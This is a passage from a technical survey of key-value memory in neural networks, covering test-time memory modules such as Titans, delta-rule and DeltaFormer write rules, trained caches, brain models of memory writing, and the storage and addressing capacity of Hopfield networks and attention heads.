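An independent test of Titans supports the memory module but not the stronger claims for it. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the design from its description because no public code existed, and trained small models that split the input into chunks of 32 to 128 tokens. On a film recommendation task, which scored models by how high they ranked the right film, the memory raised the score from 0.34 to 0.44, just below the 0.45 of a standard model that saw the whole sequence. On predicting masked words, accuracy was 5.5% with the memory and 5.2% without it, against 5.6% for an ordinary transformer. The memory mostly recovered performance lost by splitting the input. Larger chunks improved the results but required more computation.

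Di Nepi and colleagues then froze the rest of the model and let only the memory learn from new text. Over 50 passes through the data, the scores changed only in the fourth decimal place, and after that they slowly got worse. The researchers suggest that the frozen key and value projections no longer suited the changing memory. If so, a write rule and the projections that determine what it writes have to be trained to fit each other.

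Results from 2026 also show that this kind of memory can provide a useful summary without exact recall. *Titan-Llama* (2026) adds such a memory to a pretrained Llama model. In one experiment, all later attention was restricted to local windows, so information could pass between segments only through the memory. Adding the memory raised accuracy on questions about long stories from 26.8% to 35.2%, and on questions about medical records from 15.8% to 32.3%. Both scores remained below those of full attention, and the model could not reliably look up specific items in earlier segments. *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (2026) corrects its developers' own earlier results on a related design. Their model used surprise to decide which tokens to keep exactly, but the signal depended on position, because the memory needs a warm-up period before its errors are informative.

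Later methods have changed how surprise is measured and what the memory learns. *ATLAS* (2025) measures surprise over a window of context instead of a single token. It also adopts the term "test-time memorisation", since clearing the memory between texts usually leaves no lasting skill. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) drops the key-value loss and continues ordinary next-token training on the prompt. The model's starting weights come from meta-learning, which treats each training text as a test text so that the weights work well after the updates, not only before them. This design specifies no key-value pairs, so the gradient of the prediction loss determines where the model stores what the text teaches about box R.

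### One formula, and memory that stops changing

Zhong and colleagues write the matrix-based rules, and softmax attention as well, in the single form

$$S_t = G_t\, S_{t-1} H_t + C_t ,$$

where $G_t$ and $H_t$ determine what happens to the old memory and $C_t$ is the new entry. Softmax attention fits because $e^{k \cdot q}$ is itself a dot product, $\phi(k)\cdot\phi(q)$, if $\phi$ lists all the products of a vector's coordinates with suitable factors. That list is infinite, so the matrix cannot exist in a computer, and the cache of pairs stands in for it. Appending is therefore addition in a much larger space. Each rule is also a gradient step on a loss of its own.

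| Rule | $G_t$ | $H_t$ | $C_t$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $I$ | $I$ | $v_tk_t^\top$ | $-v_t^\top Sk_t$ |
| With decay | $\lambda_t I$ | $I$ | $v_tk_t^\top$ | $-v_t^\top Sk_t + \tfrac{1-\lambda_t}{2}\lVert S\rVert^2$ |
| Delta rule, $\eta = 1$ | $I$ | $I - k_tk_t^\top$ | $v_tk_t^\top$ | $\tfrac12\lVert Sk_t - v_t\rVert^2$ |
| Softmax, long context | $\tfrac{t-1}{t}I$ | $I$ | $\tfrac1t v_t\phi(k_t)^\top$ | $-\tfrac1t v_t^\top S\phi(k_t) + \tfrac{1}{2t}\lVert S\rVert^2$ |

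Plain addition is unstable because the first loss in the table falls without limit as the memory grows. In the delta rule, $H_t$ removes whatever the memory holds in the direction of the new key and leaves other directions unchanged.

Zhong and colleagues used the form to ask what happens when a context grows without end, and concluded that the memory may converge and stop learning. Their argument is clearest for a DeltaNet with one head, where $k = W_k x$ and $v = W_v x$ come from the same token vector $x$. If $W_k$ is invertible, the fixed matrix

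$$S^* = W_v W_k^{-1}$$

returns the right value for every possible key. Once the memory reaches it, there are no errors left to correct. The output then depends only on the current token, and the layer has lost its ability to learn from the context.

The conflict over box R could not occur in such a layer. If $W_k$ is invertible, tokens with equal keys have equal vectors, and therefore equal values. Two different values can share a key only if $W_k$ discards information. It does so in a multi-head layer, where keys are shorter than token vectors. This is the first factor that Zhong and colleagues say can prevent convergence. The best memory matrix then depends on the statistics of the text, which can keep changing. Decay also keeps the memory changing, and so do short convolutions, which mix neighbouring tokens into the keys and values. In a deep network, fluctuations in one layer can also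 disturb the layers above it.

For softmax attention, the argument depends on the factor $1/t$ in the last row of the table. The thousandth pair changes the memory by about a thousandth, so Zhong and colleagues conclude that updates fade and in-context learning weakens. They add that this unreasonably treats newer information as less important. However, the factor $(t-1)/t$ shrinks the weights of the older pairs at the same time, so after a thousand tokens every pair, including the newest, has a weight of one thousandth. A query that matches the newest key much better than the others can still retrieve that pair, so the difficulty is finding one pair among many. The argument is theoretical, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that practical models are considerably more complicated.

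They also combined the delta rule with a growing list, in a design they call DeltaFormer. Instead of $v_t$ it stores a corrected value,

$$u_t = v_t - \sum_{i<t} \kappa(k_i, k_t)\,u_i ,$$

where $\kappa$ measures how similar two keys are. If $\kappa$ is 1 for identical keys, the example stores $A$ and then $B - A$. Reading adds the two entries and returns $B$, although the list has lost nothing.

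One test of DeltaFormer required the model to track five elements as pairs of them swapped places, a kind of change that an append-only memory cannot record directly. With a suitable $\kappa$, one DeltaFormer layer reached 100% accuracy, while a transformer did worse and did not improve with more layers. In theory, a transformer of fixed depth that answers without intermediate steps can solve only a limited class of problems. Researchers believe this class excludes tracking swaps over arbitrarily long sequences, and DeltaFormer can go beyond that class. However, each corrected value depends on all the earlier ones, so training cannot process the whole sequence in parallel.

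### Caches made by optimisation

All of these rules write a key-value pair when its token arrives. Alternatively, one can freeze the model's weights and run gradient descent on the cached keys and values. Prefix tuning, which Li and Liang introduced in 2021, does this to adapt a language model to a task.

A simplified case shows how such training changes a memory. Suppose a query $q$ gives entry $i$ the weight $a_i$, the output is $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$, and the target is a vector $y$. Gradient descent on $\tfrac12\lVert o - y\rVert^2$ moves each value and key in the directions

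$$\Delta v_i \propto a_i\,(y - o), \qquad \Delta k_i \propto \beta\, a_i\,\big[(v_i - o)\cdot(y - o)\big]\, q .$$

Training moves each value in the direction from the current output to the target, in proportion to its attention weight. It moves a key towards the query if the key's value would improve the answer, and away from it otherwise. For the appended pairs $(k, A)$ and $(k, B)$ with $B$ as the target, the output starts at $\tfrac12(A+B)$, so the key of $B$ moves towards the query and the key of $A$ moves away by the same amount. Training therefore separates the two keys, which the write rule had left identical.

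Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues applied the idea to long documents in *Cartridges* (2025). They had a model generate synthetic conversations about a document, then trained a short cache until the frozen model made nearly the same predictions with the cache as with the text in its prompt. The trained caches performed about as well as the full documents and took up far less memory. Each set of documents needs its own training run, so the method is worthwhile only if many questions follow. The keys and values in such a cache need not correspond to any token of the document, which makes them harder to interpret than keys computed from words.

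### Proposals for writing in the brain

A brain can't append a vector to a list as software does, so it needs a physical rule for writing memories. Gershman and colleagues propose that the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, stores keys and that the neocortex stores values. The link between a key and its value could form by the Hebbian rule, but this doesn't explain how the brain would store the keys and values themselves.

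For this they turn to a model by Tyulmankov and colleagues, in which each hidden neuron is a slot for one memory. The connections into slot $i$ hold its key $K_i$, and those out of it hold its value $V_i$:

$$\Delta K_i \propto \mu\gamma_i\,(x - K_i), \qquad \Delta V_i \propto \mu\gamma_i\alpha_i\,(v - V_i).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\alpha_i$ is the activity of the slot, and $\mu$ is a signal that switches writing on everywhere, possibly a chemical such as dopamine. The local signal $\gamma_i$ marks the slot that has gone unused for longest. The rabbit and the sock in the example would go into different slots, and both would survive until the slots ran out. The rule resembles appending to a fixed-length list that reuses its oldest entries.

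Kozachkov and colleagues propose another model, which uses astrocytes, non-neuronal brain cells that can influence the connections between neurons. In their model, the astrocytes together compute how well a query matches each key and adjust the strength of the output connections accordingly, so the network computes transformer attention. The model accounts for reading the memory more than for writing to it.

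Two further models, MESH and Vector-HaSH, do not need to learn their keys. They contain a fixed scaffold, a set of attractor states that exist before any experience. An input leads the network to the nearest of these states, and learned connections from that state reconstruct the stored content. As in Hopfield's network, the attractors clean up a noisy cue, but here the stored content does not shape them. Gershman and colleagues report that a fixed scaffold can outperform a learned mapping.

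A scaffold alone does not resolve a conflict, because two statements that lead to the same state share a key. Gershman and colleagues describe models in which the addresses drift slowly, so that events close together in time get similar keys, and note that this drift accounts for many aspects of human and animal memory. With drift, the rabbit and the sock would have different keys, and a question asked soon after the second statement would match the sock's key better.

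## How many key-value pairs a context can hold

A write rule determines what the memory keeps of each pair, but a query also has to pick out the right pair from all the others. In an ordinary transformer every token adds a pair to the cache, so with a long prompt a single query may have to select among hundreds of thousands of keys. The number of keys a head can distinguish depends on how many dimensions they have, how selective the softmax is, and how the keys are arranged.

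### What the capacity theorem guarantees

Ramsauer and colleagues proved a lower bound for patterns chosen at random. They count a pattern as stored if every state in some ball around it converges to the same fixed point inside the ball, and the balls of different patterns do not overlap. The patterns are random points on a sphere of radius $K\sqrt{d-1}$, so a typical entry has size $K$. With probability at least $1-p$, the number of patterns that the network can store satisfies

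$$N \ge \sqrt{p}\; c^{\frac{d-1}{4}} .$$

The base $c$ depends on the settings through

$$a = \tfrac{2}{d-1}\big(1 + \ln(2\beta K^2 p (d-1))\big), \qquad b = \tfrac{2}{5}K^2\beta, \qquad c = \frac{b}{W_0(e^{a + \ln b})} ,$$

where $W_0$ is the Lambert function, which returns the number $w$ for which $we^w$ equals the input. The theorem applies only if the bound comes to at least 2.

Ramsauer and colleagues give two sets of values. With $\beta = 1$, $K = 3$, $d = 20$ and $p = 0.001$, the base $c$ is 3.15. Since $\sqrt{p}$ is 0.032 and $c^{4.75}$ is about 234, the theorem guarantees 7 patterns, fewer than the 20 perpendicular vectors that fit in the same space. With $K = 1$ and $d = 75$, the base is 1.37 and the guarantee is 11 patterns. The exponential growth matters only in larger spaces. With $\beta$, $K$ and $p$ as in the first set but $d = 64$, the guarantee is about 1.7 million patterns.

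The result is also sensitive to the length of the vectors. The original transformer uses $\beta = 1/8$ with 64-dimensional keys. If the entries have a typical size of 1, the formula gives 0.3 patterns, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The bound is weak here, because the memory can store many more patterns than that.

### Where retrieval of random patterns fails

Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, used methods from statistical physics to calculate the point at which retrieval breaks down as $d$ grows. The argument is simplest for patterns whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. Suppose the state is exactly one of the stored patterns. Its dot product with itself is about $d$, so that pattern contributes $e^{\beta d}$ to the sum inside the energy. Its dot product with any other pattern is a Gaussian number with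 variance $d$, so each of the others contributes $e^{\beta^2 d/2}$ on average. The pattern remains a minimum as long as its own term outweighs the rest, which allows up to

$$N \approx e^{(\beta - \beta^2/2)\,d} \qquad (\beta \le 1)$$

patterns. At $\beta = 1$ this is $e^{d/2}$. A larger $\beta$ does not raise the limit, because with more patterns than this, some other pattern probably matches the state better than the correct one does.

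If all the patterns have the same length, no pattern matches another better than it matches itself. The limit on their number then keeps rising with $\beta$, though the basins of attraction become very small. At $\beta = 1$ the number of patterns on a sphere grows as $e^{0.62d}$, whereas the theorem of Ramsauer and colleagues gives $e^{0.074d}$ for large $d$. At $d = 64$ these formulas give about $2 \times 10^{17}$ and 116 patterns, respectively.

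These figures are for retrieving a typical pattern. Requiring the network to retrieve every stored pattern doesn't change the limit for patterns on the sphere, but it can lower the limit for Gaussian patterns, because a few of them are unusually short. Lucibello and Mézard calculated that at least $e^{0.17d}$ Gaussian patterns can all be retrieved when $\beta$ is large.

A useful memory also has to cope with imperfect queries. With 1,000 patterns on a sphere in 64 dimensions, a query can be about 64 degrees away from its pattern and still retrieve it in one update, if $\beta$ is large enough. With $e^{d/2}$ patterns, the angle falls to 37 degrees. *Yet another exponential Hopfield model* (2025) describes the same trade-off for binary patterns, where capacity remains exponential but falls as the query gets noisier. Dehghani adds that a network with exponential capacity cannot necessarily store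 every possible state with a large basin of attraction.

Attention can hold fewer patterns because it divides the scores by $\sqrt{d}$. This reduces the correct pattern's exponent from $d$ to $\sqrt{d}$, while each of the other patterns adds little more than 1 to the softmax denominator. Lucibello and Mézard found that the number of patterns that can be retrieved then grows as $e^{\sqrt{d}}$, whether the task is to retrieve one pattern or all of them. This gives about 3,000 patterns for 64-dimensional keys, 82,000 for 128 dimensions and 8.9 million for 256. These figures assume entries of typical size 1, and a trained head can hold more patterns if its keys and queries have larger norms.

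### Signal and noise in one lookup

A Hopfield network has to return the stored pattern, but an attention head only has to return a value that later layers can recognise. Zhong and colleagues therefore measured how much of the output comes from the wrong pairs. Let $\kappa(k, q)$ be the function that turns a key and a query into a weight, before any normalisation. If the query equals key $k_i$, the output is

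$$v_i\,\kappa(k_i, k_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} v_j\,\kappa(k_j, k_i) .$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is the noise. Suppose that all the keys and values are independent Gaussian vectors with variance 1 in each entry. The wrong values point in unrelated directions, so the squared length of the noise is on average the sum of the squared lengths of its terms. Dividing by the squared length of the signal gives the inverse signal-to-noise ratio

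$$\text{SNR}^{-1} \approx N\, \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa(k_j, k_i)^2\big]}{\kappa(k_i, k_i)^2} .$$

The rest follows from the distribution of $k_j \cdot k_i$. For a fixed $k_i$, it is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\lVert k_i \rVert^2$, which is close to $d_k$.

For linear attention, $\kappa$ is the dot product. The numerator is $d_k$ and the denominator is $d_k^2$, so the ratio is $N/d_k$.

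For softmax attention, $\kappa$ is $e^{k \cdot q/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ is $1/\beta$. The average of $e^{2X/\tau}$ for a Gaussian $X$ with variance $d_k$ is $e^{2d_k/\tau^2}$, and the denominator is $e^{2d_k/\tau}$, so the ratio is $N/e^{2(\tau-1)d_k/\tau^2}$. The softmax also divides by the total weight, which scales signal and noise equally.

A feed-forward layer with ReLU sets negative scores to zero, which halves the average square and gives $N/(2d_k)$. The table compares the three with $d_k = 64$ and $\tau = 8$.

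| Memory | Inverse ratio | With 1,000 pairs | Pairs at which noise equals signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $N/d_k$ | 15.6 | 64 |
| Feed-forward layer with ReLU | $N/(2d_k)$ | 7.8 | 128 |
| Softmax attention | $N/e^{2(\tau-1)d_k/\tau^2}$ | 0.0008 | 1.2 million |

The difference grows with the number of pairs. Keeping the ratio at 0.01 with a million pairs takes about 104 dimensions for softmax attention and 100 million for linear attention.

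The figure of 1.2 million pairs is compatible with the limit of about 3,000 from Lucibello and Mézard because the two measure different things. With 1,000 random keys in 64 dimensions, the right key receives about 64% of the attention. The other 36% falls on wrong pairs, but their values point in different directions and mostly cancel. At 1.2 million pairs, the right key receives only about 0.15%, so the head adds a tiny copy of the right value to the residual stream, along with an equal amount of noise. The larger figure also depends on the values being unrelated, because wrong values that resemble one another add up instead of cancelling.

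Feed-forward layers do not seem to be built for precise recall. A common design has four times as many pairs as dimensions, which for random keys means twice as much noise as signal. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this imprecision is useful because it lets a layer store many unrelated facts under overlapping keys. As evidence, they cite an experiment at Anthropic that replaced ReLU with a more selective function. The layer's units became easier to interpret, but accuracy on a test of factual knowledge fell.

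### Keys that are neither random nor independent

In a trained model, keys come from tokens that share a topic, a language and a sentence structure. If the keys encode these shared features, the separation between them shrinks. Suppose 100 keys of length one share a component, and any two of them have a dot product of 0.8. The separation is then 0.2. At $\beta = 20$, a query equal to one of the keys gives that key only 36% of the weight.

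A projection can restore the separation. If the key and query matrices remove the common part and stretch the rest back to length one, and the individual parts are perpendicular, the separation becomes 1 and the right key receives almost all the weight. But the stretching also multiplies any noise in the individual part of the query, here by about 2.2.

Bielmeier and Friedland (2025), in *Effects of Feature Correlations on Associative Memory Capacity*, measured how correlated data affects the capacity of a dense associative memory with a polynomial energy. They compared 784-pixel black-and-white images of handwritten digits with random patterns of the same size. Fully random patterns differ in 392 pixels on average, whereas the digits differ in about 112. Capacity rose exponentially with the average difference for both kinds of data. When they matched the average difference, the network still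 stored fewer digits than random patterns, and the gap widened as the energy became steeper. A likely reason is that the average does not reflect the closest pairs, which fail first, but Bielmeier and Friedland leave the explanation open. Their sets contained at most 50 patterns. Millidge and colleagues similarly found that a strong separation function matters more for complex images, because these interfere more with one another. Achilli, Ambrogioni and colleagues (2025), in *The Capacity of Modern Hopfield Networks under the Data Manifold Hypothesis*, extended the theoretical calculation of Lucibello and Mézard to patterns generated by a hidden, lower-dimensional source.

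Hu, Wu and Liu (2024), in *Provably Optimal Memory Capacity for Modern Hopfield Models*, treat the stored patterns (the keys) as a spherical code, meaning a set of points on a sphere. Capacity is largest when the two closest points are as far apart as possible. They proved that this largest capacity grows exponentially with the dimension and no faster, so the theorem of Ramsauer and colleagues gives the right kind of growth, though its constants are loose.

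An earlier method, U-Hop, learns a linear map that spreads out the patterns before the memory compares them with a query. Hu and colleagues built on it with an algorithm called U-Hop+. For $M$ patterns $\xi^1, \dots, \xi^M$, it looks for the linear map $\Phi$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\mu=1}^{M} \log \sum_{\nu=1}^{M} \exp\!\left(\frac{\Phi(\xi^\mu) \cdot \Phi(\xi^\nu)}{\tau}\right),$$

which penalises pairs of patterns that lie close together. Here $\tau$ is a setting of the training loss. Hu and colleagues proved that as $\tau$ approaches zero, the closest pair dominates the loss and the best map approaches the one with the largest capacity.

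U-Hop and U-Hop+ train a linear map on the patterns they will store. A transformer's key matrix is also a learned linear map, but this one matrix has to separate the keys of prompts the model has never seen. Transformers are also trained to predict well, so training favours separating the keys only where that improves predictions.

Carefully arranged vectors can need far fewer dimensions than random ones. Ghriss and Chakraborty calculated how many dimensions 100,000 unit vectors need if no two may have a dot product above 0.2 in absolute value. Random vectors need about 1,151, while a known construction needs 361. The Welch bound, a general lower limit, is 25, but arrangements reach it only in special cases.

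Zhao and Tang (2026) tested these ideas on real images in *Phase Kernel Lifts Capacity of Dense Associative Memory*. They stored up to 500 images, added noise to one and applied a single update with $\beta = 1$. The table gives the largest number of stored images at which more than 90% of queries succeeded. Their own method, S-Hop, applies a fixed nonlinear function to every coordinate before comparing the vectors.

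| Images | Modern Hopfield network | U-Hop | S-Hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | under 10 | at least 500 | at least 500 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | under 10 | 60 | at least 500 |
| ImageNet photographs | under 10 | under 10 | at least 500 |

For random vectors with as many entries as a CIFAR-10 image (3,072), the capacity would be $e^{\sqrt{d}}$, or about $10^{24}$ patterns. Part of the gap between this figure and the measured capacities comes from the scale of the scores. When Zhao and Tang normalised the scores on CIFAR-10, the modern Hopfield network reached 870 images, a version of U-Hop reached 880 and S-Hop reached 5,000. With normalised scores, U-Hop's learned map therefore added almost nothing, but S-Hop's nonlinear function still helped. These tests used raw pixels, which are probably a harder case than a trained model's keys, since training can shape the keys.

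### Finding the right pair

A head can have room for every pair in a prompt and still not know which key a query should match. If a query about France should find the token "Paris", the query and key matrices have to encode that relation. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asks how many such relations one layer can encode. The number depends on the total key dimension $D_K$, which is the number of heads times the length of a key, and on the length $d_{\text{model}}$ of the token vectors. For $m'$ relations among $m$ tokens, Adler proved that a layer needs at least on the order of

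$$D_K \sim \frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}} \log \frac{m^2}{m'} .$$

The formula can be understood by counting bits. Specifying which $m'$ of the $m^2$ possible pairs are related takes about $m'\log(m^2/m')$ bits, and the query and key matrices have only $2D_K d_{\text{model}}$ entries to store them in. Adler also constructed matrices that come close to this limit.

The formula does not include the number of pairs in the prompt. In Adler's simplest model, a head classifies two tokens as related if their score exceeds a threshold. If the matrices separate related pairs from unrelated ones across the whole vocabulary, they also do so in any prompt. Unlike storage capacity, which limits how many keys can compete in one context, addressing capacity limits how many kinds of match the weights can encode.

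The construction explains why several heads help even if each query has only one target. If every token had its own coordinate, a single head with a key dimension of order $\log m$ would be enough. Each token's key would be a random list of $+1$s and $-1$s, and each query would be a copy of its target's key. The right pair would then score $d_k$, and the wrong ones typically about $\sqrt{d_k}$. Real token vectors have far fewer coordinates than the vocabulary has tokens, so they overlap, and every relation that a head encodes interferes with the others. With more heads, each encodes fewer relations.

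In experiments with single-layer models, accuracy jumped sharply once $D_K$ passed a threshold, which grew in line with $m' \log m / d_{\text{model}}$. Several heads still had an advantage after Adler added softmax, values and then a full transformer block with frozen token vectors from GPT-2. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with one arbitrary partner each and token vectors of 768 numbers, the formula gives a $D_K$ of about 700, up to a constant factor. The smallest GPT-2 has a $D_K$ of 768 per layer. Matching a token to another copy of itself should need a much smaller $D_K$, since the vectors already agree and a low-dimensional random projection roughly preserves dot products.

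Splitting a fixed $D_K$ among more heads shortens the keys, which lowers the storage capacity of each head. Softmax attention has enough capacity to absorb the loss, but linear attention does not. Zhong and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of a fixed width and found that using fewer heads, down to a single one, improved the linear version but made the softmax version worse. Adler finds only a polynomial gap between the two kinds of attention, while Zhong and colleagues find an exponential one, and attributes the discrepancy to how each study poses the problem.

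### Recall from long prompts

Measured recall agrees with the theory about which memories fill up first. In the hidden-identifier test of Ghriss and Chakraborty, softmax attention succeeded in 95.6% of cases and Gated DeltaNet in 0.4%. Every token of the identifier has to be right, so even a small error rate per token can greatly reduce the success rate. If the identifier takes 20 tokens and the errors are independent, the two results correspond to about 99.8% and 76% accuracy per token.

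A fixed-size memory can also do well if its comparison separates keys better. On a synthetic test in which the model reads many pairs and must then recall several of the values, a memory with squared scores still had 98.5% accuracy on sequences 16 times as long as those in training. It stored about a quarter as many numbers as the key-value cache of softmax attention at that length. In ordinary text, however, recall of the identifier fell much faster with length using squared scores than with softmax attention.

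Transformers lose accuracy well before they reach the limits for random keys. In Zhang and Bottou's tests, the transformer's score on questions about one document among many fell as the prompt grew to 32,000 tokens. Training on eight times as much text raised the score at that length, which suggests that a lack of room in the keys did not cause the whole decline. The task also requires understanding the documents, so the scores do not measure recall alone.

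Models can confuse pairs even when there are far fewer of them. In the lists of up to 20 groups that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used, models mixed up neighbouring groups in the middle of the list. Twenty random keys would be easy to tell apart in 64 dimensions, so the likely cause is that labels for neighbouring positions are similar.

These tests used models with at most 72 billion parameters, and none isolated the effect of key dimension. They therefore don't show whether recall in language models grows with $e^{\sqrt{d_k}}$, as the calculation for random keys predicts, or whether similar keys keep it below that.
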